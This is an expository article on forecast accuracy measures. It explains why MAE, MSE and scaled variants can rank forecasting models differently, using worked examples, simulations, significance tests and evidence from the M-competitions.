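The shop stocks ten products like this one and wants to forecast their total sales. The ten median forecasts add up to 0, but expected total sales are 10 × 4 = 40. If the products sell independently, the chance of selling none of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

MAE itself gives opposite answers at the two levels:

| Forecast for each product | Expected absolute error, one product | Expected absolute error, total of ten |
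|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 12.0 |

Forecasting 0 gives a lower MAE than forecasting the mean for a single product, but its error for the total is more than three times as large. This problem is visible even at the product level in the mean error, which is +4 for the zero forecast and 0 for the mean forecast.

*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (Kolassa, 2023) shows that the problem also occurs with less extreme products. Forecasts are coherent if the forecasts for the parts add up to the forecast for the whole, and retailers often want this for products, stores and regions. Kolassa takes two series with the same moderately skewed distribution, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678, and varies the correlation between them.

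| Correlation | Sum of the two medians | Median of the total | Mean of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.66 | 3.356 | 3.828 | 4 |
| 0 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 4 |
| 0.78 | 3.356 | 3.420 | 4 |

The means add up to 4 in every row. The medians fall short by an amount that depends on the correlation, so a forecaster couldn't correct the total without knowing how the series move together. The gap narrows as the correlation rises because a good day in one series is less likely to offset a bad day in the other. In the extreme case where the shop's ten products all sell on the same days, total sales are 0 with probability 0.6 and the medians do add up.

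Kolassa concludes that forecasters usually have to choose between coherence and the lowest MAE. For coherent forecasts, Kolassa recommends MSE or RMSE, or MAE if the distributions are symmetric. The distributions of daily sales of one product in one store typically aren't. Scaling the errors doesn't help, because MASE rewards the median just as MAE does.

Insurers also need totals. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, use 82,017 workers' compensation claims as an example. Claim costs have a long upper tail, and their mean is far above their median. They model the mean because it helps set adequate prices and because the individual means average to the expected cost of the whole portfolio. Premiums set at each worker's median cost would not cover the insurer's expected claims.

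### A 70% chance of rain

Forecasts of yes-or-no events show the difference even more starkly. Record the outcome as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of the outcome is then the probability of rain. Suppose a forecaster believes that this is 70%, and states a probability $x$. The expected errors are

$$\text{absolute: } 0.7(1-x) + 0.3x = 0.7 - 0.4x, \qquad \text{squared: } 0.7(1-x)^2 + 0.3x^2 = 0.21 + (x-0.7)^2.$$

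| Stated probability | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely minimizes their expected squared error by stating 70%, but minimizes their expected absolute error by stating 100%. To get the lowest MAE, they would also state 100% if they believed that rain was 51% or 99% likely, so anyone deciding whether to cancel an outdoor event would lose most of the useful information. This is a good reason not to use MAE for probabilities, and it doesn't depend on outliers, since no error here can exceed 1.

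### Naming the measure or the target beforehand

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, turns these facts into a general rule. An error measure is consistent for a target, such as the mean or the median, if reporting that target always gives the lowest expected error. Write $S(x, Y)$ for the error of forecast $x$ when the outcome is $Y$, and $t$ for the target. The measure is consistent if

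$$\mathbb{E}\,S(t, Y) \le \mathbb{E}\,S(x, Y)$$

for every forecast $x$ and every distribution of $Y$ under consideration. It is strictly consistent if nothing but the target reaches the minimum. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Consistency always refers to a particular target, so calling MAE "consistent" without naming one has no meaning.

Gneiting argues that whoever asks for a point forecast must either announce the measure in advance, so forecasters can work out the best number to give, or name the target and use a measure that is consistent for it. Otherwise the evaluation can penalise a forecaster for answering a different question. If the shop asks two analysts for "a forecast" and one says 0 while the other says 4, scoring them by MAE rewards the first for guessing which target the shop had in mind. In Gneiting's simulation, a forecaster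 who always gave the same tiny number had a slightly lower MAE than one who knew the true mean.

Real requests for forecasts are often vague about which statistic to report. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) compares the wording of three US surveys about inflation. The Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Michigan survey of consumers ask what people "expect", which a statistician would read as a request for the mean, though consumers may not read it that way. The older Livingston survey of economists just asks for their forecast.

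Announcing several measures doesn't solve the problem if they have different targets. Gneiting discusses the US Census Bureau's plan to check its population estimates against the 2010 census using five measures, including RMSE and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the observed value. MAPE's target is usually lower than both the mean and the median, so the Bureau couldn't minimise both RMSE and MAPE with one set of estimates. For competitions that use measures with different targets, Gneiting recommends letting entrants submit a different forecast for each measure.

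Kolassa (2020) also argues for separate forecasts in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, according to Hewamalage and colleagues. They add a reasonable exception for applications that need one forecast to perform fairly well on all the measures. For example, the shop's ordering system might have room for only one number per product.

The right target depends on the decision, and it may be neither the mean nor the median. Suppose the shop is choosing how many units to stock for the day, and an unsold unit costs as much as a lost sale. Its expected cost is proportional to the expected absolute error, and stocking nothing is the best choice. If a lost sale costs three times as much as an unsold unit, stocking nothing costs 3 × 4 = 12 on average and stocking ten costs 6. The best target is now the 75th percentile of demand, which is 10. An absolute error that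 weights shortages three times as heavily as surpluses is consistent for that percentile, while neither MAE nor MSE is.

### How training and output choices favour a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss on past data. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast something close to the mean, and one trained on absolute error learns to forecast something close to the median. Two copies of the same model, trained on the same sales history, could therefore forecast different sales for the shop's product: 4 with squared error and 0 with absolute error. The copy trained on absolute error would have a 17% lower MAE, and the copy trained on squared error would have a 40% lower MSE.

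Hewamalage and colleagues warn that some published papers compare methods by MAE but train only the new method on absolute loss and all its competitors on squared loss. This is unfair because part of the new method's advantage may come from the loss alone. Retraining the competitors on absolute loss would show how much. Reporting MSE as well would give some indication, but MSE would favor the competitors.

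If a model predicts a whole distribution, a similar choice arises after training, when someone must reduce that distribution to a single number. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), which predicts the time until the next event in a sequence, draws many samples from the model. It uses their median to calculate MAE and their mean to calculate MSE, so each metric is calculated from the summary that suits it. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) instead uses the predicted median for MAE, MSE and RMSE.

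The second approach can put a good model at a disadvantage on MSE. A model with the exact distribution of the shop's sales would have an MSE of 40 if it forecast the median. Another model that wrongly estimated the chance of a sale as 0.6, but forecast the mean of its distribution, 6, would have a lower MSE of 24 + (6 − 4)² = 28.

How much this matters depends on how skewed the outcomes are. Reporting the median instead of the mean always adds the square of the gap between them to the expected squared error. For one of Kolassa's two moderately skewed series, this raises the expected squared error from 2 to 2.10, or about 5%. Reporting the mean instead of the median raises the expected absolute error from 1.05 to 1.08, or about 3%. Differences of that size could change how two models rank only if their errors were already close.

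This may help to explain why some large comparisons find little harm from training a model on one measure and evaluating it on another. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas and colleagues, 2021) examined this mismatch and found only small discrepancies between measures, and Hewamalage and colleagues report that the mismatch had an insignificant effect on final accuracy. They also cite Bermúdez and colleagues, who fitted exponential smoothing models, which weight recent observations more heavily, using a combination of MAPE, RMSE and MAE. The combination gave better results overall, even when only one of the three measures was used for the final evaluation.

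These findings describe averages over many series and don't contradict the mathematics. A forecaster can probably ignore the mismatch for mostly symmetric monthly series, but not for daily sales of slow-moving products.

### Symmetric outcomes can still produce reversals

If the distribution of outcomes is symmetric, its mean and median are equal, so MAE and MSE have the same ideal forecast. They can still rank models differently, because real models deviate from that ideal and the two measures penalise the deviations in different ways.

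We can show this by changing the ten-day example from the discussion of large misses so that each day's outcome is normally distributed around a centre, with a standard deviation of 1. Model A's forecast is 2 away from the centre every day. Model B's is 1 away on nine days and 9 away on the remaining day.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected MAE | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Expected MSE | 5 | 10 |

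Model B has the lower MAE and Model A has the lower MSE, even though the same forecast is ideal for both measures. So if MAE and MSE rank two models differently on real data, that doesn't prove that one model targets the median and the other the mean.

Patton identifies ideal conditions under which MAE and MSE must agree, given enough data, if the outcomes are symmetric:

- one forecaster has all the information that the other has, plus something useful;
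- neither forecaster's model contains errors from estimating its parameters on limited data;
- both models have the correct form for the target.

The better-informed forecaster knows everything that went into the other's forecast, so they could have issued it themselves. Instead, they issue the centre of the distribution given their own information, and no other forecast has a lower expected absolute or squared error. Their expected error is therefore no higher than the other forecaster's on either measure. If any of the three conditions fails, this argument no longer holds and the rankings can differ.

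### Two measures of the mean can disagree as well

Patton's more surprising result is that naming the target isn't enough to settle a ranking either. Squared error is only one of infinitely many measures that are consistent for the mean. Take any strictly convex function $\phi$, one that always curves upwards, and define the error of forecast $x$ for outcome $y$ as

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x).$$

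This is the height of the curve at $y$ above its tangent line at $x$. Statisticians call it a Bregman loss. With $\phi(y) = y^2$ it is ordinary squared error. To see why the mean is always the best forecast, average over $Y$ and subtract the expected error of forecasting $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(x,Y) - \mathbb{E}\,S(\mu,Y) = \phi(\mu) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(\mu-x) \ge 0.$$

The right-hand side can't be negative because a convex curve never lies below its tangents. The best forecasts under all these measures are coherent, since means always add up, although Kolassa describes squared error as the only kind of measure with this property. The median also has a family of consistent measures, the absolute difference between $g(x)$ and $g(y)$ for any increasing function $g$, so a forecaster could compare logarithms instead of the original values.

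Under the three ideal conditions, every measure in the mean's family gives the same ranking, by the same argument. Patton then shows by example that breaking any one of these conditions can reverse the ranking.

In one example, two forecasters each report the correct mean given what they know, but they know different things. A "local" forecaster can see a signal that moves the outcome up or down by 1 with equal probability. A "crisis" forecaster can see whether a shock, which has a 5% probability, will lower the outcome by 5. The outcome also includes random noise with a variance of 1, which neither can see. The local forecaster's expected squared error is the variance of the shock plus that of the noise, 1.19 + 1 = 2.19. The crisis forecaster's is lower, at 1 + 1 = 2, the variance of the signal plus that of the noise.

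Replacing squared error with the Bregman loss for $\phi(y) = 2e^y$ puts more weight on errors in the upper part of the range.

| Measure, both consistent for the mean | Local forecaster | Crisis forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| Loss with more weight on high values | 2.43 | 2.93 |

The ranking reverses because the crisis forecaster knows mostly about very low outcomes, where errors are now penalized less. Both forecasters answered the question correctly, and which one is more useful depends on where accuracy matters.

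Estimation error can have the same effect. Patton simulated 10,000 values of a series that depends on its own last five values, and compared two forecasts. One had the correct form but estimated its parameters from the latest 100 observations. The other was the naive forecast, which had the wrong form but no parameters to estimate. The naive forecast had the lower MSE because it avoided estimation error. Bregman losses that put enough extra weight on extreme values reversed the ranking.

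Patton also compared forecasts of US inflation a year ahead, for 1982 to 2016. By squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts did best, followed by the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and then by consumers in the Michigan survey. Other measures consistent for the mean reversed parts of this order. For instance, the consumers beat the professionals when the measure gave enough weight to high values. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the data are better evidence that the ranking is fragile than of who forecasts best. Some comparisons were robust, such as one between two individual professionals in which the same one did better on every measure Patton tried.

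Patton therefore goes further than Gneiting and recommends announcing the specific measure that will decide the ranking, which should be consistent for the target the user needs. Forecasters can then fit their models with that measure in mind. Doing so doesn't guarantee the best result in a small sample, because a different training loss may estimate the parameters precisely enough to outweigh the mismatch with the ranking measure.

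## Simulated forecasts and the noise in each measure

In a simulation, the researcher specifies the process that generates the data, so they know the ideal forecast and can check whether an error measure ranks it first.

### A statistician, an optimist and a pessimist

Gneiting simulated a volatile daily asset value $Y_t$, the square of a normally distributed number $Z_t$ with a mean of zero and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ that changes from day to day:

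$$Y_t = Z_t^2, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 0.05 + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.20\,Y_{t-1}.$$

A high value today raises tomorrow's variance, so calm and turbulent periods alternate, as in financial markets. The variance $\sigma_t^2$ is also the mean of that day's asset value, and its long-run average is 1.

Three forecasters predict each day's value one day ahead. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and forecasts the true mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. Their scores over 100,000 forecasts were:

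| Forecaster | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist uses no information about the current state of the market but has the lowest MAE, because the distribution is very skewed. A normal variable with mean zero falls within one standard deviation of zero 68% of the time, so the asset value is below its mean on 68% of days and the statistician's forecast is usually too high. The statistician's MAE is 0.968 times the variance, or 0.97 in the long run. The pessimist's forecast is usually too low, by an average of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Days when the value falls below 0.05 add about 0.01, which brings the pessimist's MAE to 0.96.

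The margin is small and depends on the number the pessimist chose. A forecast of 0 every day would have a long-run MAE of 1.00, which is higher than the statistician's. The pessimist also has the lower expected absolute error only on calmer days, when the variance is below about 1.2. The statistician has the lower expected absolute error on more turbulent days, which dominate the MSE.

If the statistician learns that absolute error will decide the ranking, they should forecast the median instead, which is $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$. In Gneiting's simulation, this lowered their MAE from 0.97 to 0.86, well below the pessimist's, without any new information. It also raises their expected MSE by about 15%. Gneiting also scored relative error, which divides the absolute error by the forecast, and the optimist came first on that measure. Each of the three forecasters therefore came first on at least one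 common measure.

The MSE figures are also far less settled than the MAE figures, even after 100,000 forecasts. The statistician's long-run MSE is twice the average of $\sigma_t^4$, which follows from the equation for the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sigma_t^4 = \frac{0.05^2 + 2(0.05)(0.95)}{1 - \big(3(0.20)^2 + 2(0.20)(0.75) + 0.75^2\big)} = \frac{0.0975}{0.0175} = 5.57.$$

The long-run MSE is therefore 11.1, more than double the 5.07 in the simulation, whereas the MAE of 0.97 matches its long-run value. Rare bursts of extreme volatility contribute much of the long-run MSE, and 100,000 days will usually contain too few of them. This does not change the statistician's first place on MSE, because the true mean has the lowest expected squared error every day.

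### TimesFM-3 on nine artificial processes

*Foundation or Formula?*, the October 2026 comparison of Google's TimesFM-3 with classical models, used simulation for a different reason, to ensure that TimesFM-3 hadn't seen the test series during training. Its nine processes range from ones that a classical model describes exactly to ones that no classical model does, such as a sudden jump in level or growth that flattens out. For each process, the researchers generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for a total of 7,200 series in 36 scenarios. Every method then forecast the next 12 steps.

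TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 scenarios. AutoARIMA, which automatically fits a model based on a series' past values and errors, had the lowest in 10. Three other classical methods and a combination shared the remaining 10.

Different methods scored best on MASE and RMSSE for intermittent demand. In the simulated demand, a sale occurs in 30% of periods and averages five units, so the median is 0 and the mean is 1.5. The table gives the range of average scores over the four lengths.

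| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero every time | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its deciles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 |
| Average of the history | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |

TimesFM-3's standard output is the median of its predicted distribution. With that output, it ranked first on MASE and fifth on RMSSE among the six main methods at every length. When the researchers instead averaged the deciles of the same distribution (the nine values that divide it into ten equal parts), the model lost its advantage on MASE and roughly matched AutoARIMA on RMSSE.

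Gaps of about this size follow from the process itself. A forecast of 0 has an expected MAE of 1.5 and an RMSE of 2.95, while a forecast of 1.5 has an MAE of 2.1 and an RMSE of 2.54. The zero forecast also beat TimesFM-3's median on MASE at every length, so TimesFM-3's win over the classical methods on that measure is weak evidence of skill. A shop that ordered according to the zero forecast or TimesFM-3's median would keep running out of stock.

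This result held when the researchers drew the probability of a sale at random from between 10% and 60%, and when they added outliers and more variable order sizes. In all five versions, the best of three methods designed for intermittent demand had a lower RMSSE than TimesFM-3 at every length.

The paper reports RMSSE only for intermittent demand, so its results don't show whether MASE and RMSSE rank the models the same way on the other eight processes. On seven of those eight, switching from the median to the mean of the deciles changed TimesFM-3's average MASE by no more than 0.01. The gap between mean and median is therefore unlikely to reverse the ranking on those seven, although differences in how the models' errors are distributed still could.

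### How precisely a test set measures each average

A test set is a sample of the days on which a model might have to forecast. The same model would get a different MAE and RMSE next month, even if the statistical properties of the series had not changed.

Suppose a test set has $n$ independent errors from a distribution centred on zero. The variance of an average of $n$ misses is the variance of one miss divided by $n$. The variance of one miss is MSE − MAE², so dividing by MAE² gives the relative variance of the measured MAE:

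$$\text{relative variance of MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\left(\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{MAE}}\right)^2 - 1\right].$$

The ratio of RMSE to MAE therefore also determines how noisy MAE is. For normal errors the squared ratio is π/2, which gives 0.571/$n$.

The same reasoning applied to squared errors gives MSE a relative variance of $(\kappa - 1)/n$. Here $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the errors divided by the square of their average second power. Taking the root halves any small percentage change, since a 2% rise in MSE is a 1% rise in RMSE, and so divides the variance by four:

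$$\text{relative variance of RMSE} \approx \frac{\kappa - 1}{4n}.$$

| Distribution of errors | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20/*n* | 0.33/*n* |
| Normal | 0.50/*n* | 0.571/*n* |
| Laplace | 1.25/*n* | 1.00/*n* |
| Student's *t* with 5 degrees of freedom | 2.00/*n* | 0.85/*n* |

(Student's *t* resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, especially with few degrees of freedom.) These figures match the large-sample variances that *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014) gives for the standard deviation and the mean deviation. Those two measures are RMSE and MAE, respectively, measured around the centre of a sample.

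With 100 normally distributed errors, the standard error is 7.1% of the true value for RMSE and 7.6% for MAE. With 100 Laplace-distributed errors, it is 11.2% for RMSE and 10% for MAE. A 10% difference in either measure between two separate 100-day test periods would therefore not be unusual, even if the model had not changed. Halving the standard error takes four times as many forecasts.

RMSE is more precise than MAE when errors are normally distributed, but it loses precision faster as the tails get heavier, because its noise depends on the fourth powers of the errors. In Gneiting's simulation, the statistician's errors have infinite kurtosis, so the formula for the noise in RMSE does not apply.

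The difference is smaller in small test sets. Gerstenberger and Vogel drew 100,000 samples at each of several sizes. For the *t* distribution in the table, the standard deviation's relative variance is 135% higher than the mean deviation's in very large samples, but it was 28% higher with ten observations. For Laplace data, it is 25% higher in very large samples and was 12% higher with ten observations.

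### Eddington, Fisher and Tukey

Astronomers and statisticians were already arguing about this noise over a century ago. In *Stellar Movements* (1914), the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the mean absolute error over the mean square for judging the accuracy of repeated measurements. The blog post *a century ago* quotes the passage, in which he calls the mean absolute error "the simple mean residual irrespective of sign".

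Ronald Fisher (1920) took the opposite view in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation*. As Hampel (1973) recounts in *Robust Estimation*, Fisher stressed that the mean deviation is only 88% efficient for strictly normal data. This is the ratio of 0.5 to 0.571 in the table above, so the mean deviation needs about 114 observations to estimate the spread as precisely as the standard deviation does with 100. Hodson adds that Fisher let Eddington state in a footnote to the paper that absolute errors often gave better results in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers.

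In 1960 the statistician John Tukey showed that a few outliers are enough to make the mean deviation a more precise measure than the standard deviation. He assumed that most errors come from a normal distribution and a small fraction come from another with the same centre but three times the standard deviation. He calculated that the mean deviation becomes more precise when that fraction reaches 0.8%. This figure was too high; Hampel gives a corrected value of 0.18%, and Gerstenberger and Vogel give 0.175%. At 0.8%, the standard deviation already needs 35% more observations than the mean deviation to be equally precise.

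Nobody could reliably tell a sample with so little contamination from a purely normal one. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, considers Tukey's decisive insight to be that some standard methods are extremely sensitive to seemingly negligible departures from their assumptions. Fisher's theorem was correct, but a forecaster would rarely know that their errors were normal enough for it to apply.

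Still, this argument for MAE is weaker in forecasting than it was in astronomy. Eddington and Fisher wanted to estimate the spread of a set of measurements, and for normal data either statistic, once rescaled, estimates the same quantity. In forecasting, MAE is lowest on average for forecasts of the median, and RMSE for forecasts of the mean. A shop that needs forecasts of the mean therefore can't rely on MAE to choose a model, however precisely it is estimated.

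### Comparing two models on the same days

The noise in each model's own score can make the uncertainty about which model is better look much larger than it is. Both models are scored on the same outcomes, so a surprising day usually raises both models' errors.

Suppose the outcome $Y$ is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One model always forecasts 0, and another always forecasts 0.5. The difference between their squared errors is

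$$(Y-0.5)^2 - Y^2 = 0.25 - Y,$$

which has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 1. If the researcher tested the models on separate sets of days, the variances of their squared errors, 2 and 3, would add up to 5. With 100 days each, the standard error of the difference would be 0.22. Testing both on the same 100 days reduces it to 0.10, which is enough to detect a true difference of 0.25 most of the time.

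The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, works directly with these differences. Write $d_t$ for Model A's loss minus Model B's at time $t$, $\bar d$ for the average of the $n$ differences, and $h$ for the number of steps ahead that the models forecast. The statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n}\Big(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\Big)}},$$

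where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. If the two models have the same expected loss and $n$ is large, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

The covariances matter because errors in forecasts made several steps ahead overlap. Suppose two models forecast demand three days ahead, and a factory closes without warning on Wednesday. The forecasts for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday were all made before the closure, so all three could miss for the same reason. Treating them as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is.

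The loss is the researcher's choice, and it can change the verdict. Take the two models from the ten-day example, in which Model A misses by 2 every day, and Model B misses by 1 on nine days and by 9 on the other. With absolute loss, $d_t$ is +1 on an ordinary day and −7 on a bad one. With squared loss it is +3 and −77. If one day in ten continues to be bad and the days are independent, the statistics are:

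| Number of days | DM, absolute loss | DM, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | −0.66 |
| 100 | 0.83 | −2.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.64 | −6.59 |

Positive values favour Model B and negative values favour Model A. After ten days, MAE and RMSE already rank the models in opposite order, but the gap between the models is not distinguishable from noise on either measure. From about 90 days, Model A is significantly better on squared loss, while the difference in absolute loss is still not significant. From about 550 days, Model B is also significantly better on absolute loss. Collecting more data won't settle the disagreement, because Model B has a lower expected absolute error but a higher expected squared error.

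If Model B's bad days came in runs of three, as they might for three-day-ahead forecasts, loss differences one day apart would have a correlation of about 2/3, and those two days apart about 1/3. This would make the variance in the formula about 1 + 2(2/3 + 1/3) = 3 times as large. After 1,000 days the statistics would shrink to about 1.5 for absolute loss and −3.8 for squared loss, so only Model A's advantage in squared loss would remain significant.

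*Foundation or Formula?* mainly uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the size of each difference between two methods with its rank. It also uses a paired t-test, which is based on the average difference. It doesn't use the Diebold–Mariano test. Its simulated series are independent of one another, so there is no correlation over time to allow for, and its real series have only three forecast origins each, too few for the test to detect much.

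The two tests led to different conclusions in 17 of 180 comparisons. The largest group of these compared TimesFM-3 with the naive forecast on intermittent demand. TimesFM-3 was significantly better at every length by the t-test (p < 0.0001), but the signed-rank test showed no significant difference. TimesFM-3 was slightly less accurate on 65% to 72% of the series, while the naive forecast had very large errors on a minority of them. So the conclusion can depend on how the researcher summarises the differences across series, even when every score is a MASE.

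### How common are such cases?

Because the true process is known in a simulation, it can show that a measure can rank the better forecast second. It can't show how often this happens with real series, because the researcher decides which processes to include and how many series to draw from each. For example, intermittent demand makes up one-ninth of the series in *Foundation or Formula?* only because the study uses nine processes and draws the same number of series from each.

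To check how realistic their simulated series were, the researchers compared them with 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, a 2018 forecasting contest. They described each series by four features, including the strength of its trend and seasonal pattern. Only 48.5% of the M4 series had a close match among the original simulated series. Drawing the parameters of the nine processes at random raised this to 75.8%.

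Only 1.5% of the M4 series were closest to the intermittent-demand process, and M4 contains no truly intermittent series. The disagreement between MASE and RMSSE on that process is therefore of little relevance to monthly data like M4's, though it could matter a lot to a retailer with many slow-moving products.

Even closely matched simulated series barely predicted which method would be more accurate on an M4 series. For each M4 series, the researchers used the ten most similar simulated series to predict TimesFM-3's accuracy relative to AutoARIMA. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual results was only 0.06.

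## How often the rankings differ on real data

On real series, absolute and squared error measures usually rank models similarly overall, but they often put different models first when several are strong. The method of combining errors across series can change a ranking more than squaring the errors does.

### Five series out of 1,001

The M-competition, whose results appeared in 1982, compared more than 20 forecasting methods, most of them on 1,001 economic series. According to the *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, the original paper reported several accuracy measures but offered little interpretation, leaving others to draw their own conclusions.

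In 1986 Zellner named a Bayesian method the most accurate in a forecasting competition because it had the lowest RMSE. Two years later Chatfield re-examined the results and found that five of the 1,001 series largely determined the RMSE ranking. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount the dispute in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) also attributes good MSE results in the competition to a small number of series, and explains this by differences in scale.

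Suppose a method misses by 10 on each of 996 series and by 10,000 on each of five others whose values are much larger. Those five account for 99.98% of the total squared error and 83% of the total absolute error, so replacing RMSE with MAE would reduce their dominance but not remove it. Dividing each series' errors by a typical error for that series, as MASE and RMSSE do, addresses the difference in scale more directly.

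### Armstrong and Collopy's test of RMSE

Armstrong and Collopy tested whether a ranking of methods on one group of M-competition series would hold on another. They drew five subsamples of 18 series from 90 annual series, and five of 20 or 21 from 101 quarterly series. They ranked 11 methods in each annual subsample and 13 in each quarterly one, using each of six error measures. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of subsamples. The table gives the average correlations for three of the measures.

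| Measure | Quarterly, 1 step ahead | Quarterly, 8 steps | Annual, 1 step | Annual, 6 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| MAPE | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of forecasts that beat a random walk | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

(A random walk forecast is another name for the naive forecast.)

Armstrong and Collopy found that RMSE ranked forecasting methods inconsistently from one group of series to another, with an average correlation of 0.20 between the rankings. They concluded that researchers shouldn't use RMSE to compare methods across series.

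That advice is sound for RMSE as they calculated it, but their test doesn't show that squaring was at fault. They pooled errors in the original units, so series with large values could dominate, and they didn't test MAE, which has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The share of forecasts that beat a random walk counts every forecast equally, whatever its units. That share is the same for absolute and squared errors, because the smaller of two absolute errors also has the smaller square. The difference between 0.20 and 0.70 therefore comes mostly from how the measures combine unlike series.

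They also calculated that RMSE would need 170 series to match the reliability that the share of forecasts beating a random walk has with 18 series. This figure isn't sound, because their formula for the significance of a rank correlation requires the number of items ranked, here the 11 methods, and they entered the number of series instead.

A less prominent result in the same paper compares absolute and squared errors more fairly. For each series, Armstrong and Collopy divided a method's total absolute error over the whole forecast horizon by the random walk's. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Theil's U2, which divides the method's RMSE by the random walk's. Both ratios remove the units. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 on the annual series and 0.991 on the quarterly ones. Swapping two adjacent methods in a ranking of 11 would lower the correlation from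 1 to 0.991, so squaring the errors made almost no difference to the ranking.

The design of the test probably helped the MAE and RMSE rankings agree. Each series had only one forecast origin, and errors from a single origin often grow steadily with the horizon. If a method's errors over six years are in the proportions 1:2:3:4:5:6, its RMSE is 1.11 times its MAE, however accurate the method is. Methods with the same ratio of RMSE to MAE rank in the same order on both measures.

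Small samples can also exaggerate disagreement between measures. When Armstrong and Collopy ranked methods by six measures, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.34 on 18 annual series and 0.68 on all 90. The correlation between the rankings by RMSE and by the median error relative to a random walk rose from −0.31 to 0.79.

### Scaling matters more than squaring in the M5

The M5 competition provides a much larger check, with 42,840 series. Of these, 30,490 each cover one product in one store, and the rest are totals at 11 higher levels, such as departments, stores and states. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues, 2021) uses 76 random splits of the product-store series into two halves and compares the rankings of the top 50 entries in each half.

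When Hewamalage and colleagues gave each of the 12 levels equal weight, the average correlation between the halves was 0.70 for both MASE and RMSSE, compared with 0.99 for both when they averaged over all the series directly. RMSSE was at least as stable as MASE at 11 of the 12 individual levels. On these data, squaring the scaled errors didn't make the rankings less reliable. The researchers attribute unstable rankings mainly to differences in the scale or importance of the series.

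They also compared the rankings that different measures gave on the full dataset. This shows the effect of changing one feature of a measure at a time.

| Feature changed | Measures compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | MASE and RMSSE | 0.94 |
| Squaring, with dollar weights | Weighted MASE and weighted RMSSE | 0.93 |
| Dollar weights | MASE and weighted MASE | 0.76 |
| Dollar weights | RMSSE and weighted RMSSE | 0.73 |
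| Scaling | MAE and MASE | 0.68 |

With 50 entries, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that an entry typically moves about 5 places between the two rankings (the root mean square of the changes in rank), and a correlation of 0.68 means about 12 places. Someone who compares MAE from one M5 analysis with RMSSE from another would find a correlation of only 0.63 and might attribute this to squaring, although most of the difference comes from scaling.

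Agreement might be lower than 0.94 among a more varied set of entries. These 50 scored best on the official measure, a weighted RMSSE, so entries that forecast medians were less likely to be included. Hewamalage and colleagues also caution that correlations between unstable measures are unreliable.

### How averaging ranks can hide or create reversals

In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and colleagues found small discrepancies between measures, and the smallest were between measures in the same category (percentage, relative or scaled). MASE and RMSSE are both scaled measures, so this agrees with the M5 result.

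Koutsandreas and colleagues judged methods by their average rank, which can remove some reversals. In the earlier example, Model A always misses by 2, and Model B misses by 1 nine times and by 9 once. If each miss came from a different series, Model B would rank first on nine series and second on one, whether the errors were absolute or squared. Its average rank would be 1.1, and Model A's would be 1.9. Averaging the errors themselves would still favor Model B on MAE and Model A on MSE.

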